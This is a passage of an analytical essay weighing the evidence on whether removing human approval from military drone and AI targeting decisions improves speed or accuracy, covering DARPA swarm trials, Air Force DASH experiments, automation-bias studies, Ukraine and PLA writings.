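The largest field trials were part of OFFSET, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a single commander in a virtual reality headset directed up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that a single human can.

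The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software picked suitable robots nearby, planned their routes and replaced drones whose batteries were low. Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University. In Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, Shane Clark of Raytheon BBN, which led the team, said the commander dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals".

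To find out whether the job overloaded the commander, Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates counted as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. But the trial had just two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The researchers also couldn't fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they took the visual part of the workload from a model made for a different task.

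The trial shows that one person can task a hundred robots, but its larger limitation is that it didn't test whether that person could also judge a hundred strikes. Printed tags stood in for enemy fighters, civilians and bombs, and each robot looked up a tag's number to learn what it represented, so nobody had to work out whether a figure in a doorway was armed.

A force that counts only "one operator" will also underestimate how many people it needs to keep the swarm running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of a field team in the same program, describes five roles. The commander follows the mission, an operator turns the plan into tactics, an engineer watches the network and the condition of the robots, and a field officer and support staff handle the rest. Better software may shrink that team.

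Later work suggests that sudden changes in the number of drones matter as well as the total. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its color. Accuracy fell when the number of drones jumped by eight or more from one clip to the next, but showed no clear pattern when it rose by two or four. An operator facing a surprise attack would see a jump of the larger kind. The participants were online volunteers with a few minutes' training, though, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring. They also note that the number of drones an operator can manage depends on what the drones do and what the operator must do for them.

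For an attacking swarm, the pace of the strikes may matter more than the ratio of drones to operators. Most of the OFFSET aircraft could fly for 10 to 20 minutes. If each approval takes five seconds, one person could approve a hundred drones' strikes one after another in a little over eight minutes, within a single flight. If all hundred had to hit within a minute, that person could approve only twelve.

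### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 ARI, a US AI policy advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided that Congress was notified. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI wants human approval to be the default, so that anyone who removes it has to justify doing so.

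ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, and that five is a cautious minimum. One of the two studies it cites for this measured how long drivers in a laboratory needed to understand the traffic around an automated car. Locating other cars is simpler than deciding whether a truck carries soldiers or a family, so the minimum for weapons could be much higher.

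The five-second minimum is also hard to reconcile with the rest of ARI's argument. ARI holds that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator can't process and override a recommendation, so automatic and manual modes are practically the same. By that standard, an operator given five seconds may only rubber-stamp the recommendation, which the minimum is supposed to prevent. ARI accepts that the minimum doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight and that operators also need training and well-designed displays. ARI's historical example is also doubtful. It says the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still approved the mistaken engagement.

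The rule would do little harm in most fights. In five seconds, a drone at 40 m/s flies 200 meters and a subsonic missile flies 1.5 km. A supersonic missile flies 5 km, and the delay could decide whether a ship survives, but the exemption for urgent defense would cover that case. The proposal doesn't specify whether the five seconds apply to each target in turn or can run for many targets at once. A hundred drones would require 500 seconds if taken in turn, but only five if taken together, which would give the operator a twentieth of a second for each. A workable law would have to settle this, and would probably do better to specify what the person must be able to check.

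### Time pressure in an attack

Attackers also face deadlines. Ousborne describes trucks that launch cruise missiles and drive away before anyone can hit them. Suppose a truck leaves five minutes after firing, and the nearest weapon is 50 km away and flies at 300 m/s. The weapon needs 167 seconds to get there, which leaves 133 seconds to find the truck, pass on its position and approve the strike. A five-second approval uses less than 4 percent of that. Even a full minute might fit if software handled the rest as quickly as it did at Project Convergence. Paul Scharre, whom ARI quotes, made the same point in 2016. Homing missiles already steer themselves, so a person who only authorizes targets may not add much delay.

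Drones that hunt other drones may be an exception. Two drones that start 400 meters apart and fly toward each other at 40 m/s each meet in five seconds, which is too little time for a human to approve the shot. Their targets are machines, though, so automating those shots would stay within the limit Murray set. Forces usually have much more time against people and vehicles on the ground, so an advocate of removing human approval there needs another reason, such as jamming that cuts the link or evidence that the machine chooses better.

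## What tests and combat show about removing the operator

If a machine chooses targets better than a person, or equally well but faster, a force gains by removing the person even when it has minutes to spare. To test this premise, an army would send the same force with the same software against the same opponent twice, once with a person approving each engagement and once without, and count the wins and mistaken shots. Public tests rarely work this way. Most compare people who have AI tools with people who don't, so they measure how much the tools help.

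### The simulations behind "we're going to lose"

The closest thing to such a test was System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), a program DARPA ran with the Army. It simulated a future company of 200 to 300 soldiers reinforced by swarms of autonomous drones and ground robots. Real soldiers commanded the simulated machines and could interrupt them. At an Army conference in October 2020, a panelist who worked on the program said the soldiers interrupted them constantly. A robot that needs permission to fire has to send a picture of the target and wait for someone to look at it and press a button. The panelist called this "an eternity at machine speed" and added, "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose."

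The remark comes from Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*, whose reporter had to agree not to name the speakers in order to attend. The article gives no scores, number of SESU runs or measurement of the delay, and DARPA and the Army don't appear to have published the data. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* later reported that interruptions slowed units so much that they lost to companies with less human involvement, but the Breaking Defense article reports no such result. The panelist may have been describing what happened in the simulations or predicting what would happen in a war.

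Even a clear set of losses would be hard to interpret. Breaking Defense called the simulated world "radically simplified" and noted that AI could not yet do the same things in the real world. If the simulated robots seldom mistook a friend or a civilian for an enemy, a soldier who checked their targets had few mistakes to catch, so the simulation would have shown the full disadvantage of checking and almost none of the benefit.

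The article also gives two reasons for autonomy that don't depend on how fast people think. The first is that a robot that needs permission can't act when it loses its radio link, and sending pictures or video takes a strong link that an enemy will try to jam. The second is that people who closely direct an AI limit it to tactics they could have thought of themselves. An Army researcher whose team had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights said one lesson was not to expect an AI to behave like a human. This second reason supports letting software choose how to maneuver, but a person could still approve each shot.

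Another DARPA program, Squad X, gave small units of soldiers and Marines AI and robots with sensors. Its manager, Philip Root, expected the units with AI to decide faster than their opponents, but he said in AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons* that they decided more slowly. They planned in depth and prepared several courses of action, while their opponents decided quickly because they were always reacting. Root gave no scores either, and the units with AI could see more of the battlefield, which may explain their advantage. Still, his account fits Spinney's reading of Boyd, in which the side that decides faster can be losing.

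### AI pilots

In August 2020 an AI won all five of its simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot in DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials. The result is good evidence that software can outfly and outshoot a person in a simulator. It is less relevant to human approval of shots, because the simulator gave the AI its opponent's exact position and the only other aircraft was an enemy. The trials also never tested an AI that needed a person's approval to fire.

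DARPA and the Air Force then put AI into a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. The officials who announced the flights did not say which aircraft won. These flights, like the one Frank Kendall took, suggest that the flying skill carries over from the simulator to a real jet. They used no live weapons, and the opponent was known in advance.

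The Air Force's drone wingmen would take this technology closer to combat. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) names Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A as entrants in the program. A useful trial would have the drones fly the same mission first with a pilot approving each missile shot and then without that approval. The approval delay would probably matter less than in a gun duel. A missile that averages 1 km per second takes a minute to travel 60 km, so five seconds for approval would add about 8 percent to the time.

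### Faster targeting with a person still deciding

Project Convergence, a 2020 Army exercise, cut targeting from tens of minutes to tens of seconds, one of the largest reported gains in speed with a person still approving every order. The Army's figures are too vague to show exactly where the time was saved, but they limit how much of it approval could have taken. If the old process took 20 minutes and the new one took 40 seconds, approval in the new process took at most 40 seconds, or about 3 percent of the original time. The other 97 percent would be the time saved when software took over finding the target and passing on its location.

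General Murray also claimed a gain in accuracy. In the Cold War, he said, the Army considered a tank gunner ready for battle after he correctly identified 80 percent of the vehicles on a set of flash cards. He put the best algorithms on the Army's experimental platforms at about 98.8 percent, according to Breaking Defense. The two figures come from different tests, and the 80 percent is a passing grade, so they don't show how a trained gunner and an algorithm would do on the same images. Murray treated the algorithm's answer as a recommendation and left the decision to fire to the soldier. Breaking Defense suggested that a person and a machine together might be more accurate than either alone, but cited no measurements.

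The Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find and manage targets, provides similar evidence on a larger scale. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that, with Maven, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had depended on more than 2,000. They also say the system cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but that number may describe the saving in staff, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100. They report that in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven brought senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The commanders still made the decisions. None of these figures measures how many of the targets were wrong, which is the main thing a human check is supposed to affect.

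### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has come closer to a controlled comparison. In 2025 it held three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), each on a different part of battle management, which means deciding which forces to use against which targets. Software companies and an Air Force team had about two weeks to build tools for battle management crews. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the crews worked through a scenario without the tools, then through similar but not identical scenarios with them. A 2026 experiment called MASH combined tools from all three DASH experiments.

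| Experiment | Task | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, mid-2025 | Recommend what could be done about a target | Baseline | Seven times faster, with no more mistakes |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some of them unworkable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write complete plans of action | About 19 minutes, 48 percent of plans viable | Under a minute, 97 percent viable for the best tool |
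| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks | 1 assignment in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 in the same time, by one captain's account |

The AI's reported speed advantage in DASH 2 depends on what is counted. Breaking Defense calculated from the test's figures that the AI produced plans 400 times as fast as people did. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast. Both figures exclude the time a person still needs to read the plans and choose one.

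Choosing among AI-generated solutions could become a large job. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A commander who took five seconds to review each of 6,000 solutions would need more than eight hours. In practice the tools rank their solutions and people look at the top few, so the ranking strongly influences the decision.

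Accounts of DASH 2 also differ on the quality of the AI's plans. Henley, who writes for the Air Force unit that hosted the experiment, reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI's plans weren't always viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and he expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future". Both men could be right if the human plans were often flawed too. In one case Henley described, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, a list of 6,000 would contain 1,800 bad ones. Henley wrote that a single change to an algorithm would have raised the valid share to more than 90 percent.

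The best numbers for advocates of autonomy come from DASH 3, an Air Force experiment. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best tool's plans were viable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the human plans. But this compares the best of several tools with human performance in general. Ohlund listed other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, which the people sometimes forgot and the software did not.

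The company behind the 97 percent tool had also reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The one-minute figure doesn't include that human work. In the Air Force's model, making an executable plan takes 13 steps, and DASH 3 covered one of them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The results are still impressive and suggest that software should write the first draft of many plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

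The 2026 results provide less evidence. The MASH figures in the table come from a quote in Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, in which Captain Adam Sochia compares his team's work with the tool to its work a week earlier. Some of the improvement may have come from a week of practice. The DASH design has the same problem, because crews did the baseline run before they used the tools. Henley gives no error rates. In July, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported only initial trends, while the analysis was still under way. Another DASH event put a Space Force officer in charge of a joint crew, but *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Executive Gov) gives no speed or accuracy figures.

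In all these experiments a person kept the final decision. Nobody measured what would have happened if the software's top-ranked plan had gone ahead without review. If a tool really is right 97 percent of the time, a reviewer who is right less often could make things worse by overruling it. To find out whether review helps, the Air Force would need to record how often its crews rejected good plans and how often they caught bad ones.

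### What Ukraine automates, and why

Both sides in Ukraine use drones on a huge scale, but apparently too few are fully autonomous to supply the evidence that these experiments lack. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls the war empirical proof that human oversight gives way in modern combat, yet acknowledges that full autonomy remains rare. Most of the autonomy it describes steers the drone through jamming, avoids collisions or guides the last stretch of the attack, and most systems keep an operator in or on the loop. Philip Breedlove, a former NATO supreme commander, gave a similar description of Ukraine's more advanced sea drones. He said a person picks the target, and the boat then maneuvers and attacks by itself.

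Jamming explains much of this. Suppose that ten drones attack targets that people have chosen, and jamming cuts the link to six of them in the last few hundred meters. Those six will probably miss without terminal guidance but might all hit with it, so the force could gain up to six hits without anyone deciding faster. The same reasoning holds whenever a link fails after a person has chosen the target. The person can no longer call off the attack if a civilian appears in the final seconds, as is already the case with most homing missiles.

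Ukraine also wants autonomy because it is losing drone operators. Since 2024 an elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon has hunted Ukrainian forces behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Front-line units have 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they are supposed to have. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defense minister, says the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". In the near term, he plans to let operators fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine, though he ultimately wants full autonomy.

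An operator can move out of danger and still make the decisions. Ukrainian officials say that armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025. Crews controlled them from safe places and reloaded them every 48 hours. This is strong evidence that remote control can work, though it depended on a working link. But remote control doesn't fix the shortage of people. If a strike takes three to six people, as Bondar and Mande found, a country short of soldiers has a reason to automate more of the work even where the link is good.

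Speed matters most in Ukraine's air defense. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. Because the targets are unmanned and arrive in large numbers, the case for automatic fire is the defensive one that US policy already accepts. For attacks, Ukraine's Avengers software can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera video, but people check the targets and assign the weapons. If such software made mistakes at the rate implied by Murray's 98.8 percent, reviewers would have to find about 144 a week.

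The measured effects of removing the operator are much less clear than the reasons for doing it. The piece on Ukraine reports that officials credited drones with more than 80 percent of enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025, and that cheap drones and AI identification cut the time from spotting a target to striking it from days to minutes. The first figure covers all drones, including those that people steer to the target by hand. The second combines the effects of cheaper weapons and better software. Neither figure compares hit rates with and without terminal guidance, which would measure the value of resisting jamming, or compares strikes that a person approved with strikes that nobody approved.

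### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A human check is worth the delay only if the person sometimes disagrees with the machine and is right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on this, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

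People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate amount switched 25 percent of the time, and those with the most switched 16 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. But switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

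In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9 percent. Among only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was an AI or a person.

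That is encouraging for anyone who wants soldiers to check machines, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task before they received any advice, answering 77 percent of practice questions correctly. The civilians got 52 percent, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to follow advice. The adjustment for practice scores should reduce this problem. The civilians also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

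Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures are probably misleading as a measure of how often people reject good advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in 44 percent of all rounds, which makes about 520 easier rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly every such round, including those in which the cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers say their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

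Real operators have a harder task than the participants did, for at least two reasons. Participants in both studies gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which forced them to look at the aircraft. A crew that sees a hostile symbol first, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, has no independent answer. The AI in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, and a weapon good enough to field would presumably be wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies, so the weapon's operators might miss more of its mistakes than the cadets did.

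The experiments can't show whether a force would do better without the operator, because the researchers set the AI's accuracy. An AI that is right half the time would be useless alone. A fair test would use a real recognition system and compare the errors it makes alone with the errors that remain after people review its work. It would also have to count the correct identifications that reviewers changed to wrong ones.

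### The person's share of the gain

As other steps get faster, a fixed delay for approval takes up more of the total. This is the best argument that advocates of removing the person can draw from Project Convergence and DASH. Suppose approval always takes ten seconds:

| Time for all other steps | Total with approval | Effect of removing approval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes 10 seconds | Less than 1 percent faster |
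| 30 seconds | 40 seconds | A third faster |
| 2 seconds | 12 seconds | Six times as fast |

An army with slow communications would therefore gain almost nothing by removing the person, and should automate the paperwork first. Once it has, it might find that the person causes most of the remaining delay. In every row, though, removing the person saves the same ten seconds, which will seldom matter for an artillery strike on a parked vehicle but could decide the outcome for a gun firing at a swarm of drones.

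In the cases with published speeds for targeting or planning, a person still made the final decision, so the measured gains came from automating the steps around that person. No one has measured the further effect of removing the person, which could be a large gain in some fights and a loss in others. SESU's panelist thought removing the person was decisive but released no numbers. AlphaDogfight showed that a machine can be the better pilot, and the fighting in Ukraine gives a sound reason to let a drone finish an attack after it loses its link.

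The Air Force could fill the gap with little extra effort. DASH crews already work through scenarios with and without AI tools, so the organizers could add a third run in which the software's first choice goes ahead without review. The scenarios would have to include friendly aircraft, civilians and an opponent who feeds the software false data, because those are the conditions in which a reviewer is supposed to be useful.

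## Whether the Chinese military intends to remove human judgment

Much of the case for removing human operators from American attacks rests on the expectation that China will remove them first. Frank Kendall and others have mostly presented this as a prediction. Evidence that could test that prediction includes US Army assessments, Chinese prototypes and patents, thousands of articles by Chinese officers and engineers, purchasing records and China's statements at the United Nations.

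Much of this evidence concerns command decisions (whether to attack, where and with which forces), but the adversary premise is about weapon release, the decision to fire a particular weapon at a particular target. A general could make every command decision while drones choose whom to hit, so a promise that commanders will stay in charge doesn't mean a person will approve each shot. The systems that People's Liberation Army (PLA) units have also fall far short of what PLA officers hope to build.

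### The US Army's statement about "machine-driven guidance"

The strongest official support for the premise comes from *Operational Environment 2024-2034* (2024), a forecast of the conditions of large wars over the next decade by the intelligence staff of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC). According to a passage that appears in SOFREP's *Army Identifies China's Emerging "Precision-Attack" Strategy*, China's leaders want to take individual soldiers out of decisions as far as possible and rely on "machine-driven guidance" instead. TRADOC contrasts this with the US Army's reliance on its soldiers' intuition and improvisation.

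TRADOC gives corruption in the PLA's ranks, especially the lower ones, as the motive, and doesn't mention speed. That matters because leaders who automate out of distrust will want headquarters to make the decisions, and waiting for a distant headquarters to approve a shot may take longer than letting a soldier on the spot approve it. The passage also concerns the individual soldier, not the commander. A soldier who always fires on a computer's prompt is still in the loop, though he exercises little judgment.

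Other parts of TRADOC's forecast fit poorly with a plan to do without people. General Gary Brito, who led TRADOC, wrote in the foreword that China was improving its military education to build a strong corps of noncommissioned officers, the sergeants who lead small units. An army that meant to take all decisions away from its lower ranks would have less reason to build one. TRADOC also reports that China is funding research on teams of crewed and uncrewed machines.

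In the SOFREP article, a repost from the defense site Warrior Maven, the writer concludes that China's plan for long-range precision strikes relies on AI for lethal attacks "without seeming to require human intervention". In a written statement to the site, the Army's TRADOC described a network that uses AI to find weak points in US forces and then combines Chinese forces to strike them. The statement didn't address who would approve the strikes, so the claim about human intervention is the writer's inference.

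Army analysts may have seen secret reporting that supports their judgment about the individual soldier, but the passage cites no Chinese order or text that a reader could check. It is better evidence of what US intelligence officers believed in 2024 than of what Chinese leaders had decided.

In January 2026 TRADOC's successor, T2COM, published a more detailed account of Chinese tactics, *How China Fights Against a U.S. Army Brigade Combat Team*. It follows a Chinese armored brigade through an attack of about 24 hours. Drones find targets and pass them to the brigade's commander and artillery, while jammers disrupt American communications. Each attacking company flies three to five first-person-view drones, which a pilot usually steers through a camera. The paper never discusses removing people from decisions. That omission proves little, since the paper is a training aid about equipment and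 formations, but the brigade it prepares American soldiers to fight is very different from the millions of self-directing drones in James Lacey's scenario.

### Testimony, patents and prototypes

Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2025 that the PLA was developing drone swarms, robotic infantry, undersea drones and systems that make decisions by themselves (Cheung 2025, *The PRC's Robotics Industry*). He expected these to speed up coordination and reduce reliance on human oversight, which might give China an advantage in fast-moving fights. But he said the PLA's centralized command might slow the move to fully autonomous warfare.

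Reduced reliance on oversight could mean anything from one operator watching ten drones to nobody watching. Cheung's examples also vary in how much control humans have. He describes robot dogs whose AI lets them identify targets and choose when to engage, but he notes that when China brought armed robot dogs to a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, soldiers operated them by remote control. At that year's Zhuhai air show, the state arms maker Norinco displayed a pack of "Machine Wolf" robots, with one type to scout, one to carry supplies and one to shoot. Companies use air shows to sell their products, so the display is reasonable evidence that the machines exist and walk, but it doesn't show how well they choose targets or whether the PLA would let them.

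Cheung also reports that full autonomy in combat drones remains a challenge, and that China has shown prototypes of undersea drones but still has trouble adding them to its fleets in large numbers. His testimony supports the view that China wants more autonomy and has the industry to pursue it, but he doesn't identify a decision to remove people from weapon release.

The Wall Street Journal has reported on Chinese patents for drone swarms, on swarms that launch from trucks, and on a simulation in which drones modeled on hawks hunted drones modeled on doves. This evidence is more specific than the general warnings. A patent shows that an engineer thought a method worth protecting, but many patented methods never reach a military unit. Launching swarms from trucks makes saturation attacks easier, but the trucks would work the same way whether a person or software approved the targets. In the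 simulation, machines chose targets faster than a person could follow, but those targets were other drones. The case for automatic fire is strongest in fights between drones, and General John Murray was ready to consider it for the United States in such fights.

### Kill chains in Chinese research

Larry Wortzel, a former member of the commission that heard Cheung, has warned about Chinese "kill chains" that use AI. A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. AI can speed up many parts of that sequence without taking over the decision to fire, so the phrase does not necessarily mean automatic killing. American software did this at Project Convergence, where a person still approved every order.

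The PLA certainly wants faster kill chains. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The journals, 16 in all, either belong to PLA institutions or regularly publish PLA researchers. Most of the work on AI concerned weapons and kill chains, and it covered nearly every step:

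| Step | Examples of Chinese research |
|---|---|
| Find | Spotting small targets from a drone, recognizing radar jamming |
| Classify | Telling types of aircraft groups apart, sharpening underwater images |
| Track | Following ships, keeping a drone on its target |
| Aim | Guiding a missile over the last stretch, planning its path |
| Predict intent | Telling an attack drone from a scout or a decoy |
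| Support command | Planning fires, placing forces, making some decisions autonomously |

Most of these tasks come before or after the decision to fire. Only the last row includes research on letting software decide, and even there much of the work would produce plans for a person to read.

Some Chinese officers write about the decision to strike itself. Gao and Chen, from an air defense brigade in China's Eastern Theater Command, described a system that resembles a ride-hailing service. It posts a live list of targets, works out which weapons could hit each one, assigns the strikes and ends by "autonomously closing the kill chain". Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote about cheap drones that divide tasks among themselves, get through defenses and carry out saturation attacks. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology expect groups of uncrewed systems to become the "main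 actors" in war as their autonomy improves.

These passages are the best Chinese evidence for the adversary premise, because they come from serving officers and military researchers and describe machines assigning strikes. They still leave room for human judgment. Gao and Chen call their software a decision-support system, so a commander might approve the target list before the software assigns the weapons. Zeng describes drones dividing up tasks "according to operational objectives", which someone has to set. In American terms, either system could have a human on the loop or out of it.

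Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of PLA units using AI in logistics, and many accounts of its use in education and training. They found only concepts in the PLA's publications for using AI to speed up the OODA loop or to make many machines work together, with no concrete applications or published outcomes.

As a later sign of progress, they cite a January 2026 report on Chinese state television that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested swarm software on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. The drones flew in formation and divided up tasks such as scouting several targets at once. DARPA's commander at Fort Campbell had directed up to 139 aircraft in 2021, so the Chinese figure is larger, but both describe one person directing many drones. The broadcast described reconnaissance, so it doesn't show how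 the PLA would approve strikes if that many drones were armed.

For the review, RAND's researchers sometimes worked from abstracts because many of the journals don't offer full text online. They also caution that academic work may not represent what units do. Secret programs would not appear in these journals, so the lack of published applications doesn't prove that none exist, but anyone who claims the PLA already fights this way needs another source.

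### What the PLA's newspaper tells its officers

*PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, and the clearest public record of what the military is willing to tell its officers. On December 31, 2024, *PLA Daily* stated that AI cannot replace human decisions, which was already a familiar theme in the paper.

For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the newspaper's articles on military theory from 2023. Of about 370 articles, 132 discussed intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI is built into weapons, command and decision-making. Forty dealt with AI in military decisions and 27 with uncrewed weapons.

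The writers disagreed, or at least emphasized different futures. Some called for keeping a human in the loop because AI doesn't understand the laws of war and might kill innocent people indiscriminately. One warned against removing weapons completely from human control. Others wrote that people would continue to control the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

But some expected AI to take over in three phases. First it would advise commanders, for instance by finding past battles that resemble the current one. Then it would write whole plans from a commander's guidance. Finally, it would run the entire process from planning to combat and "dominate battlefield decisionmaking". Supporters pointed out that AI had already beaten most people in professional examinations and might surpass most commanders. They also cited AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned only by playing against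 itself and then beat an earlier program trained on human games. In their view, future AI might predict wars without learning from human experience, and only another AI could defeat it.

A reader could therefore quote *PLA Daily* accurately on either side. The two views partly concern different periods, since a writer can insist on human control of today's systems while expecting to give it up later. Neither group of writers was issuing orders. Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the dangers of military AI well but pursues it anyway, hoping to design a new kind of war that the United States would have to respond to.

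His findings conflict with RAND's on one point. Takagi found concern in many articles that uncrewed weapons could escape control, strike first by mistake or escalate a crisis. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or escalation. The two studies cover different years and kinds of writing. Engineers who publish on missile guidance have less reason to discuss escalation than officers who write about military theory, so the difference doesn't show that the PLA has stopped worrying about these risks.

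In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, searched more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. One 2025 article argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

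Part of that increase comes from the paper's growing interest in AI. Articles mentioning AI, uncrewed systems or intelligentization rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the share of these articles that affirmed the commander's authority went from about 5 percent to about 6 percent. Its editors kept printing the claim that a person must remain in charge even as the paper's enthusiasm for AI grew.

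Lim cautions that *PLA Daily* articles show what position the PLA has repeatedly endorsed and declined to revise, not what officers privately believe, because nothing appears in the newspaper without institutional authorization. His count also comes from keyword searches, not a close reading of each article.

The larger difficulty in using these statements to judge the adversary premise is that most of them concern commanders. Lim finds that the newspaper discusses autonomy using the same three categories as American writers, and that it describes commanders who delegate limited autonomy but keep the power to intervene. That is compatible with a human on the loop, and perhaps with weapons that choose their own targets inside an area a commander has approved. The newspaper is good evidence against the idea that the PLA openly plans to replace its commanders, but much weaker evidence that a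 Chinese soldier will approve each shot.

### What the PLA is buying

Purchasing records can show intent in a way that articles can't, because an organization that asks for bids usually plans to spend money. Lim discusses a March 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who drew on thousands of the PLA's procurement requests. They found that the PLA was prototyping AI for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support, and argued that China was further along than most observers assumed.

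This evidence concerns prototypes rather than just aspirations. But a procurement request shows what a unit wanted, and the supplier may deliver something worse or nothing at all. The request also seldom shows how the unit will use the product. A program that recognizes ships could highlight them on an officer's screen, or it could steer a missile toward whichever ship it finds. To know which, an analyst would need the contract's requirements for human approval or the weapon's rules of engagement.

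Wang and colleagues describe a Chinese military parade on September 3, 2025, that included uncrewed systems, and footage of a GJ-11 combat drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. The pairing, which resembles the US Air Force's planned drone wingmen, suggests that the PLA expects at least some of its drones to fight alongside people, though the footage doesn't show how much the pilot would control.

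### How Party control pushes both ways

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and its leaders have to worry about loyalty as well as winning battles. One result, described in TRADOC's statement, is that leaders who think their soldiers are corrupt may prefer instructions from a machine because it can't be bribed.

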